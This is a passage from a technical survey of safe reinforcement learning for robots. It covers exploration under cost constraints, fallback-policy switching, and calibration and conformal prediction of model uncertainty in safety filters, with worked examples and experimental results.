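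Dyna-SAuR subtracts the size of the filter's correction from the reward to train the policy to propose acceptable actions. For example, if the filter cut a proposed action of 0.4 to 0.15, the reward would fall by 0.25. The algorithm keeps separate records for the policy and the model. The policy learns from the proposed action and the reduced reward, while the model learns from the executed action, since only that action caused the next state.

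Because the filter corrects uncertain actions as well as dangerous ones, the penalty also leads the policy to avoid states that a later filter might allow. Dyna-SAuR trains a new policy from scratch in every iteration, which should keep the new policy from inheriting the restrictions of an earlier filter.

A filter also determines what data the agent collects, because the real system executes only the filtered actions. On Hopper, the shield replaced every action, so all the real data came from the backup controller holding the robot upright, and the GPs received no data about hopping.

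## Exploring while keeping the constraint

Any agent that has to stay within its budget during training can end up, like the shielded Hopper, without the data it needs to improve. It can run only policies it can certify, meaning those whose cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. Early in training the set of plausible models is large, so the agent can certify few policies, and often not the best one. To shrink this set and certify more policies, the agent needs data from regions where the model is still uncertain, but it can collect that data only with policies it can already certify.

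### Why seeking reward is not enough

For example, a delivery robot might have three routes. Route A earns a reward of 10. Route B earns between 5 and 7 and crosses a polished floor with plenty of room to skid. Route C would earn 20, but it has the same polished floor and runs beside a staircase. The robot can certify A and B as safe, but not C, because its wheels' grip on that floor is unknown.

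The usual remedy for too little exploration is optimism, or rating each policy by the highest reward it could earn under any plausible model. Without the constraint, an optimistic robot would try C. The constraint limits it to A and B, and it takes A in every episode because B can earn at most 7. It therefore never touches the polished floor and never certifies C. A single trip along B would earn about 4 units less than A, but if it showed that the wheels grip well enough for C, the robot would gain 10 units in every later episode.

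DOPE, which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, is for problems small enough to list every state and action. It combines optimism with pessimism and has guarantees for both safety and reward. Wendl and colleagues note that methods of this kind require too much computation in high-dimensional problems. The related algorithms ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL extend the approach to continuous states and actions.

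### Expanding first, earning reward later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, split training into two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the task. From the set $\mathcal{S}_n$ of policies it can certify, it runs the one that could pass through the most uncertainty:

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

After a fixed number of episodes $n^*$, the agent switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set. The delivery robot would start with B because B's floor is the least familiar.

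In the theory, the certified set grows in small steps. A new policy $\pi$ joins it if an already certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi',f) + D(\pi,\pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ limits how much the expected cost can differ between the two policies. If their actions never differ by more than $x$, then

$$D(\pi,\pi') \le T\,x\left(L_c + \frac{T\,C_{\max}L_f}{\sigma_w}\right),$$

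with $L_c$ and $L_f$ the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. Take 100 steps, a noise level $\sigma_w$ of 0.1, and set the other constants to 1. Then $D$ can be as large as $100{,}100\,x$. A certified policy with a worst-case cost of 15 leaves 10 of a budget of 25, so the agent can add only policies whose actions differ from it by at most 0.0001. Changing an action by 0.5 would take about 5,000 such expansions, even if the worst-case cost fell back to 15 each time.

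The theorem assumes known reward and cost functions, normally distributed noise, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, a known limit on the RKHS norm, and at least one safe policy to start from. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs then stays within the budget. The final policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best one that $H$ expansions could reach, provided the first phase is long enough:

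$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4\,d_x\,\sigma_0^2}{\epsilon^2\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_w^2)}.$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the GP's standard deviation before any data, and $C$ is $1+\sqrt{d_x}$ times the largest of $\sigma_0$, the maximum cost per step and the maximum reward per step. For four state coordinates, 100 steps, $\sigma_0 = 1$, $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and a tolerance of 10 out of a possible reward of 100, the right-hand side exceeds 700 billion even with no expansions. The theorem shows that a finite number of episodes is enough, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many a real agent needs.

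The practical version of ActSafe drops the comparison between pairs of policies. It accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, and these policies are still safe if the set of models contains the real system. For tasks with camera images, it uses an ensemble of recurrent state-space models as this set and enforces the budget with a log-barrier optimiser like the one in CERL.

A network with random initial weights can't be used to certify anything, so the practical version also lacks the safe starting policy that the theorem requires. It first collects 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. According to As and colleagues, this is less than 5% of all the data, and they compare it to a supervised trial in a controlled setting. In Safety Gym, it still amounts to 200 episodes of 1,000 steps.

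ActSafe, using GP models, explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the mean model alone was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no constraint. Because ActSafe explored cautiously, its model led to a lower reward when the agent later had to swing the pole up.

On three camera-based Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds, ActSafe had much lower costs after the warm-up than LAMBDA, constrained policy optimization and a version of SafeDreamer, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. As and colleagues also made the tasks harder by removing the intermediate rewards that guide the robot to its goal. On these versions, ActSafe did far better than an agent that collected data only for the task reward, and it exceeded the budget just once. This shows that seeking uncertainty helps, but not necessarily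 by enlarging the certified set. The other agent may have failed simply because it never came across a reward.

### Switching to a fallback policy

ActSafe's guarantee allows arbitrarily low reward during the first phase. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues proposed in January 2026, works on the task from the first episode. It requires a fallback policy $\hat\pi$, trained in a simulator or on logged data, and can hand over to it at any moment. Before each action the agent calculates

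$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the cost so far. $\hat Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the fallback policy from then on, with an uncertainty penalty added at every step. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 3, and $\gamma^t$ has fallen to 0.5. An action with $\hat Q_c = 50$ gives $\Phi_t = 28$, so the fallback policy takes over. After more episodes the model is less uncertain and $\hat Q_c$ falls to 40, which gives $\Phi_t = 23$, so the agent may take the same action. The range of permitted behaviour therefore grows without the agent having to list the safe policies.

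The policy learns in a simulated task that ends whenever this rule would trigger the fallback. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from that point. For example, a car might pass close to an obstacle or take a wider path. Passing close triggers the fallback after 5 units of reward, and the fallback policy would earn another 4. The wider path earns 12, so the car learns to take it. If later data show that passing close is safe, the simulated task no longer ends there. The car can then earn 15 by passing close, so it learns to do that instead. The simulated task has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

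The agent still needs a reason to collect data near the obstacle. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the reward at every step,

$$\left(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \gamma^{t/2}\lambda_{\text{expand}}\right)\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

The second weight shrinks more slowly. At step 200 with $\gamma = 0.99$, the first weight is 0.13 and the second is 0.37, so uncertainty late in the episode still affects the result. On the cart-and-pole task, a medium bonus worked best. The agent failed to expand its safe region with a small bonus and gave up too much reward with a large one.

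### What the SOOPER theorems guarantee

SOOPER's theory makes assumptions about the dynamics similar to ActSafe's. It also requires a fallback policy that meets the budget under every initially plausible model and, from any state, accumulates no more cost than the best policy would. Wendl and colleagues state that, under these conditions, every episode stays within the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$.

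Their proof has a gap when the dynamics are noisy. It assumes that the predicted cost from the state the agent reaches is no higher than the average over all the states it might have reached, which is false whenever the agent is unlucky. For example, ignoring discounting, an action with a 24% chance of causing a total cost of 100 and no cost otherwise has an expected cost of 24, so the rule allows it under a budget of 25. If the action turns out to cause no cost, the rule allows another such action. An agent that plans to take both has an expected cost of $24 + 0.76\times 24 \approx 42$, even if its model is perfect. The proof works for deterministic dynamics. With noise, the agent would also have to avoid using the part of its budget that is left only because it was lucky.

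This gap didn't show up in the experiments. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, and SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five test tasks.

The second theorem concerns cumulative regret, the total reward that the agent loses during training compared with the best safe policy $\pi^*$:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^N \big(J_r(\pi^*,f) - J_r(\pi_n,f)\big) \le O\!\left(\gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\right).$$

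If the information gain $\gamma_{N\log N}$ hardly grew, 100 times as many episodes would increase the total loss tenfold, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. The bound rules out long stretches of poor performance, which ActSafe's theorem doesn't. But the average loss tends to zero only if the information gain grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition, but only very smooth Matérn kernels do.

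The neural version replaces the GP with a probabilistic ensemble and uses the networks' disagreement as $\sigma$. It also learns the reward and cost functions. This version has no known error bound, so the uncertainty penalty no longer has a guaranteed value.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five tasks: a cart that swings up a pole, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a Safety Gym navigation task and a simulated race car. They trained each fallback policy with SPiDR in simulators whose dynamics differed from the test task, for example in pole length, motor strength or friction. The agent then continued learning on the test task. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard constrained learners, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which don't guarantee that the constraint holds during training. All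 the algorithms started from the same policy, and each ran with five seeds.

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed safe. It also stayed safe on a version of the cart-and-pole task where the agent saw only camera images.

When the switching rule was combined with CRPO instead of the simulated task that ends at the switch, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward. The switching rule seems to account for the safety, while the simulated task helps the agent find better policies. Without those early endings, the agent had no signal that it was relying on the fallback policy, and its costs remained high on two tasks.

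A good fallback policy also guides exploration. In one navigation test, the goal's radius was 0.15 instead of the 0.3 used to train the fallback. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when the fallback kept them safe. An agent that started from the trained policy but used simple braking as its backup was safe and made progress, though more slowly than SOOPER.

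On the real race car, the agent had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. In this experiment, SOOPER safely earned about twice the reward of its simulator-trained starting policy. In a second experiment, the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions (roughly ten minutes of driving), and SOOPER again improved on it safely across five seeds. Wendl and colleagues report no competing algorithm on the real car, so these results don't show whether a less cautious method would have broken the constraint.

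### A minimum of uncertainty instead of a bonus

The best weight for an exploration bonus depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose one safe policy earns a reward of 10 and passes through 1 unit of uncertainty, while another earns 7 and passes through 5. With a bonus of 1 per unit, the agent picks the second, although the first would also have given it some new information.

SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning), which Vignola and colleagues published in May 2026, turns exploration into a constraint. In episode $n$ the agent solves

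$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta \;\text{ for all } m,\qquad J_\sigma(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_\sigma,$$

where $J_\sigma$ is the expected total of $\|\sigma\|$ along the trajectory. The first constraint is the reduced budget that applies to every sampled model. The second demands a minimum amount of uncertainty. If $d_\sigma = 0.8$, the agent in the example takes the policy that earns 10, because it is already informative enough.

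The sampled models are complete functions that the agent draws from the GP before training. After each episode, the agent clips them wherever they fall outside the new error band. Clipping can't move a function further from the real dynamics as long as those dynamics lie inside the band, so a sample that started close to them stays close.

Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the minimum. The theory sets

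$$d_\sigma = \frac{\epsilon\,\sigma_w}{2\,G_{\max}\,T\,\beta_n},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost of a step. If every safe policy passes through less uncertainty than this, the mean model predicts the reward of each one to within $\epsilon/2$. Choosing the best policy according to the model then loses at most $\epsilon$.

The safety theorem needs normally distributed noise, a known norm limit and a starting policy that meets the budget with some margin in every initially plausible model. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that passes the sampled constraints stays within the real budget, in all episodes. One $\delta$ covers a failure of the GP bound and the other covers the chance that no sample is close to the real system. If the prior mean and the kernel are also smooth enough, exploration ends after at most $\bar n$ episodes, where $\bar n$ is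 the smallest number that satisfies

$$\bar n \ge \frac{C\,\gamma_{\bar nT}^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on the problem. Halving the tolerance therefore takes at least four times as many episodes.

With $\epsilon = 1$, $\sigma_w = 0.1$, 100 steps, $G_{\max}=1$ and $\beta = 6.55$, the theoretical minimum is so small that exploration could stop only once the standard deviations along the entire episode added up to less than 0.00008. Vignola and colleagues instead choose $d_\sigma$ by experiment and keep it fixed. If it is too high, no policy can meet it, so the agent drops the constraint early and behaves greedily from then on. $d_\sigma$ therefore still needs tuning, though a poor choice should affect only reward, not safety.

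On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only on exploration.

### What happens when only the mean model has to be safe

The mean-only version of SBSRL, which applied the cost constraint only to the mean prediction, violated that constraint on both simulated GP tasks. The constraint limited how fast the pole rotates in the pendulum task and how far the cart moves from the centre in the cart-pole task. Over five seeds, the full version stayed safe and still came close to the best possible reward.

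These experiments didn't follow the theory exactly. The planner treated the constraints as penalties, and the main results came from sampling the model's error afresh at every step, which lets errors cancel out over a rollout. Vignola and colleagues separately compared per-step sampling with using functions that stay fixed throughout training and with redrawing the functions each episode. All three methods earned similar rewards. Only redrawing the functions each episode led to constraint violations, which were very small and occurred only on the cart. Keeping errors consistent along a trajectory made no visible difference here, but this is weak evidence because the comparison covered only two simple systems.

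For the real race car, Vignola and colleagues gave each of the five networks in the ensemble its own cost estimate, and first trained them on 25,000 transitions from a safe but slow policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes with three seeds. Its budget of 15 units of lost kinetic energy allowed it to brush the tyres but not crash into them. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while the mean-only version had higher costs during training.

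The neural version was also safe in every episode on five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Each task had 25 online runs, five from each of five separately trained starting points. The mean-only version earned about as much reward but did not satisfy the constraint consistently. MBPO, which does not use pessimism, violated it on some tasks, and SOOPER was safe but earned less. On the cart-and-pole task, larger ensembles left more room below the budget and reduced the reward slightly.

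The GP theorems don't cover the neural version, because nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the real dynamics. The comparison with the mean model is still useful evidence, because it changes only how the agent applies the constraint, and the effect is in the same direction with GPs, with neural networks in simulation and on a real car.

### Safe policies that small steps cannot reach

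A robot that knows how to pass a pillar on the left might do better to pass it on the right. Every policy in between drives into the pillar, so the robot can't get from one to the other through small safe changes. ActSafe's theorem guarantees a good result only among the policies that its expansions can reach. The SBSRL theorem covers only policies connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies.

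The margins in these theorems can also create gaps between good regions. If the only policies that link two such regions have a cost of 23, a budget of 25 allows them, but a required margin of 3 lowers the limit to 22 and excludes them. Collecting more data and drawing more samples reduces the margin, which can reconnect the regions.

In practice, an agent may explore further than the theorem guarantees, because SBSRL tests a policy's predicted cost, not its distance from earlier policies. If the model learns enough about steering from driving on the left, a policy that takes the route on the right can pass the test directly.

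The SOOPER regret bound has no such restriction because it relies on the strong assumption about the fallback policy instead. If the fallback policy can rescue the robot from any point along the best route, the robot can follow that route for one step, then two, handing control to the fallback policy each time. These partial attempts provide the data for going further. In the pillar example, the robot can start to pass on the right and then turn back. The assumption fails where turning back is impossible, as in a jump.

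### Learning without resets

All three algorithms learn in episodes, so something has to return the system to a starting state each time. Every SBSRL run on the race car needed 75 resets. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without resets as an open problem for their methods.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, September 2025) had already proposed an algorithm for this setting, called SageDynX. It learns from one uninterrupted trajectory and has to keep every state safe, which is stricter than limiting the expected total cost. Like SafeMPC, it always has a plan for returning to a known safe set. As soon as it takes an informative measurement, it replans from its current state without carrying out the return.

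An agent with an uncertain model can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues show that the attempt is informative whether or not the agent gets there. Without noise and with a Lipschitz constant of 1, one-step model errors of at most 0.01 can move the system at most 0.1 from its planned position in ten steps. If it ends up further away, the model must have been wrong by more than 0.01 at some step, and the agent has recorded that step. Otherwise, the agent has reached a state within 0.1 of the one it planned to measure.

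In SageDynX, the agent compares the highest reward that any plausible model allows with a low estimate of what its best certified policy would earn. It stops exploring once the gap is small enough, because further exploration can't gain much even if parts of the dynamics remain unknown. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn everything before it starts on the task.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays safe at all times, and the agent finishes exploring after a finite number of plans and ends up with a policy close to the best it could reach. The number of plans grows roughly as $1/\epsilon_c^2$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the error the agent tolerates in one step. It also grows exponentially with the planning horizon if the closed-loop Lipschitz constant is above 1. Unlike the safety guarantee, the reward guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps ahead.

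Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the data that any algorithm needs for a final error of $\epsilon$. For the squared exponential kernel and $n_x$ state variables, the bound grows as $(\ln\frac1\epsilon)^{n_x/2}/\epsilon^2$, while their own algorithm needs about $(\ln\frac1\epsilon)^{2n_x}/\epsilon^2$. They describe the two as matching up to logarithmic factors, but with four state variables and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two differ by a factor of almost 10,000, ignoring constants.

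SageDynX was tested in simulation on a drone with six state variables and a car with four, using ten seeds each. Both had to follow a reference path while staying within limits on their states. One baseline never updated its model. Another explored for a fixed period before attempting the task, much as ActSafe does, with 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. SageDynX strayed from the path at first while it gathered data, but soon performed almost as well as a controller given the exact dynamics. Its cumulative regret was about a tenth of the baselines', though part of that advantage depends on the length of the second baseline's exploration period. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

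Learning without resets requires more knowledge at the start. The noise must be bounded. The agent needs a safe set that a known policy never leaves, and it must be able to steer between any two states in that set under every plausible model. It must also know the dynamics inside the set almost exactly for the reward guarantee to hold. A drone that can already hover and move slowly in open air might meet these conditions, but a walking robot that has not learned to stand would not.

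## Testing and correcting uncertainty estimates

A safe agent acts on its model's estimated uncertainty, so its safety depends on how accurate that estimate is. Neural networks have no theorem bounding their error like the one for Gaussian processes, so the designer has to compare the estimated uncertainty with real errors and correct it. Wendl and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model on data. However, their safety theorem requires an error band that holds at every state and action, and recalibration only makes the band right on average.

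### Coverage, ranking and validity under a new policy

A safety decision may need three things from an uncertainty estimate. Coverage means the 90% range contains the true value 90% of the time. Ranking means the stated uncertainty is higher where the error is larger. Validity under policy shift means both still hold in the states a newly optimised policy will visit.

Suppose a robot spends 90% of its steps on open floor, where its model's position errors are between 0.5 and 1 cm, and 10% beside walls, where they are between 10 and 20 cm. Three versions of the model make the same predictions but state different ranges:

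| Range on open floor | Range beside walls | Coverage | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 cm | ±1 cm | 90% | None |
| ±0.1 cm | ±2 cm | 0% | Correct |
| ±1 cm | ±20 cm | 100% | Correct |

The uniform ±1 cm range covers exactly 90% of steps, as a 90% range should, but it is wrong at every step beside a wall. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, point out that ranges of equal width can be calibrated and still not show where the model is unsure. The overconfident version that ranks its errors correctly is easier to repair, because multiplying its ranges by ten gives the version in the last row. The uniform range would have to grow to ±20 cm everywhere to cover the errors beside walls, and the robot might then avoid doorways.

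Even the version in the last row is right only for the kind of driving that produced the data. If a new policy drives twice as fast and the wheels begin to slide, the error beside walls might reach 50 cm while the stated range stays at ±20 cm.

### From one step to a whole trajectory

A range that covers the true value at 95% of steps can still miss it at least once on most trajectories. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a trajectory fall inside their ranges is $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$. Covering the whole trajectory with 95% probability would require about 99.9% coverage at each step.

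In practice, errors often repeat within a trajectory, which can leave more trajectories without a miss. If the same 5% of trajectories miss at every step, the other 95% have no misses. But 95% coverage per step doesn't guarantee this. It allows an average of 2.5 misses per 50-step trajectory, enough for every trajectory to have at least one.

One-step coverage also does not measure how prediction errors compound over a rollout, so the designer has to test predictions as far ahead as the agent plans.

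Average coverage can also hide failures near the constraint boundary. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 95% coverage allows 50 misses. If the robot spends 50 steps close to a wall, all the misses could happen there. Testing those states separately would reveal the problem, but a cautious robot has few records of them. Even if the predicted range contained the true outcome in all 20 of 20 independent test steps near the wall, the true miss rate there could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

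### Reliability diagrams and recalibration

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. For each of several levels $p$, the model gives a value that the outcome should stay below with probability $p$. The designer counts how often the outcome stays below that value on fresh data and plots this frequency against $p$. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line.

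If a model predicts normal distributions with the right means but standard deviations half the correct size, the result is:

| Stated probability | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 21% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 79% |

The range between the 5% and 95% levels should contain 90% of outcomes, but it contains only 59%.

Kuleshov and colleagues correct such a model by fitting a second function on held-out data. This function converts each predicted probability into the observed frequency. They recommend isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. In the example, the corrected 95% level lies 3.29 of the model's standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.64.

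The calibration score was the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies, so a lower score is better. Over eight standard data sets, recalibration reduced the average score of a Bayesian neural network from about 0.12 to 0.03. Ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between networks, were not recalibrated and averaged about 0.13, so they were no better calibrated than the Bayesian network was before recalibration. For linear regression, recalibration made the score slightly worse on two of the eight data sets.

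The correction depends only on the stated probability, not on the state, so it adjusts a given probability the same way on open floor as beside a wall. It therefore can't fix a model whose uncertainty estimates don't reflect where its errors are large.

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds recalibration to the learning loop. After each round of experience, the agent trains the model on part of its data and fits the correction on the rest. The paper proves that, with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy. The same argument applies to expected cost. However, the model must be calibrated on the states that this policy visits, and the result is an average over those states. A model that ignored the current state and always predicted the overall frequency of each next state would satisfy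 the theorem, but it could not predict any particular collision.

In their robot simulations, recalibrating a probabilistic ensemble never reduced the reward, and on a running robot it halved the data needed. They did not measure constraint violations, but their test on supermarket stock planning suggests how recalibration might affect a constraint. There, recalibration reduced unmet demand from 17,358 units to 9,327 but raised waste from 3,148 to 7,466. The total penalty fell by 18% (14% in the paper's text). If waste had been the constrained cost, recalibration would have increased it.

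### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds a range from held-out errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Suppose an agent has 99 held-out errors and sorts them by size. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. If that held-out error is 4 cm, the prediction plus or minus 4 cm is a 90% range.

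In general, for $n$ held-out errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the limit is the $k$-th smallest error, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Certifying that failures are rare takes a lot of data. For a miss rate of 0.1%, $k$ is larger than $n$ unless the agent has at least 999 held-out errors.

A range of ±4 cm everywhere has coverage, but it doesn't rank predictions by how uncertain they are. The agent can add ranking by dividing each error by the model's standard deviation $\sigma$ before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.6, the range becomes $\pm 2.6\,\sigma$. This gives a value for an ensemble's multiplier $\beta$, which no theorem provides, but the coverage holds only on average.

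The 90% coverage is also an average over possible sets of held-out errors. The coverage for one particular set follows a beta distribution (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*). With 99 errors, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so with an unlucky set, an agent could be treating an 85% range as a 90% range. With 10,000 errors, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

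To cover a whole trajectory, the designer can use only the largest error along each trajectory, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) do in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. With 99 held-out trajectories, the 90th smallest of these maxima gives a range that contains the entire next trajectory with 90% probability, even if errors repeat from step to step. The drawback is that the range is as wide at the first step as at the last.

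*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calibrates a separate range for each step of a rollout, so the early ranges can be narrower. The simplest way to combine such ranges is to add up their miss rates. A 90% guarantee over 50 steps then allows a miss rate of 0.2% per step, and calibrating to that rate requires at least 499 held-out trajectories.

### Why a new policy breaks the guarantee

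The argument from ranks requires the held-out errors and the next error to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Whole episodes are exchangeable if the same policy runs them all from randomly drawn starting states, but successive steps within an episode generally are not, because each state depends on the one before.

A policy update breaks exchangeability between episodes too. If the agent measures a 4 cm error range while driving slowly and then uses it to plan faster routes, the new errors come from a different distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the change in the controller causes it. Measuring the errors again produces a new range, which leads to another policy, and so on.

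Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by widening the range before each update. They study other agents that react to the robot, such as a pedestrian who steps aside for a car. If $q_j$ is the limit measured under policy $\pi_j$, the next policy must allow for errors up to

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + G\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where $G$ limits how much a change in the robot's actions can change the other agents' paths. The new policy itself depends on $r_{j+1}$, so they also assume that a change in the allowance alters those paths by at most $\kappa$ times as much. When the measured limit is below the current allowance, this gives

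$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the initial allowance was 8 metres, the measured limit was 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next allowance was therefore 3.82 metres, and by the fifth update it had fallen to about 1 metre.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the target was 90% coverage of whole trajectories. Coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes when the model was recalibrated after every episode without the extra allowance, while the full method maintained the target coverage. With the quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, with or without the allowance. The other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the robot's policy had little effect on their paths.

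The method needs a lot of data for every policy. It needs at least 150 runs to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence in the measured limit, and the simulations used 1,000 and 200 runs per update. It also needs a valid $G$, which comes from Lipschitz constants that are hard to know for a real pedestrian. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset for controllers based on barrier functions, where the errors depend on the robot's own trajectory.

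Another approach gives more weight to held-out errors from situations that the new policy will meet more often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such methods require comparing the old and new distributions, which is difficult in high-dimensional spaces. Weighting cannot help if the old data contain nothing like the new situations.

### A calibrated filter on a simulated highway

Tabbara and colleagues tested conformal prediction in a safety filter for a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. They trained five networks to estimate how safe the car would remain under a learned backup policy. They measured how much each network overestimated safety on 10,000 held-out states and set a correction that covered 94% of these errors. The filter subtracted the correction from each new estimate and switched to the backup policy when the result was zero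 or less. The ensemble let the original controller continue if at least one network's corrected estimate was above zero, and otherwise used the backup policy of the network with the highest corrected estimate.

| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
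| All five together | One per network | 4% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so most of the differences between networks amount to one or two violations. The comparison with no filter does not isolate the effect of the correction. Making the correction larger did not steadily reduce violations.

The network with the largest correction was clearly the least safe. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large correction makes the filter switch early, in states that the backup policy rarely saw during training. A simpler possible explanation is that a network needs a large correction because it is inaccurate. If so, the held-out errors correctly showed which filter was worst, but subtracting a constant could not fix it.

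Their second stage avoids the problem of a changing policy by fixing the filter. They then run it from fresh starting states and count the failures. With two violations in 50 runs, as with the ensemble, the true rate is below about 12% at 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues describe conformal guarantees as typically post hoc. This kind of test can certify a finished policy, but an agent that has to stay safe while learning needs a guarantee before it first runs each new policy.

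### Adaptive conformal prediction

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the range after every observation. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the truth fell outside the range at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a changing rate $\alpha_t$ and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - e_t).$$

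A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider range. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, three misses in a row take it below zero, and the range becomes unlimited.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

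Since $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, the average miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any data. In the example, the average miss rate after $T$ steps can exceed 10% by at most $3/T$, which is 0.3 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 6 points after 50.

This guarantee holds even if the policy changes at every step, but it doesn't ensure coverage at any particular step. A range that is unlimited at 90% of steps and empty at the rest would have the right average coverage but be useless. The range also widens only after a miss, which can be too late. A car that meets ice for the first time could slide off the road, and the algorithm would count this as only one miss. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds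 bounds on coverage over shorter periods.

The weakness is clearest when a miss is itself a violation. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) tunes $\beta$ for algorithms that search for good settings under a safety constraint, making the search more cautious when the violation rate is too high. The method doesn't need a norm bound, but a target violation rate of 10% permits about ten violations in 100 trials, and the algorithm needs violations to learn how cautious to be.

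### Adaptive thresholds in safety filters

An adaptive conformal margin eliminated nearly all violations in the control-affine filter by Zhou and colleagues. Filters that use camera images have more often had a fixed threshold. UNISafe and the shield in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) both set their uncertainty thresholds before deployment. The shield switches to a fallback controller when a robot seems likely to spill a bottle.

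*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold for switching to a learned backup policy while the robot operates. ACoFi predicts the safety value of each proposed action. When the next image arrives, it calculates an updated value and records how far the prediction exceeded it. It subtracts the current conformal limit on these errors from the next prediction and switches to the backup policy if the result is too low.

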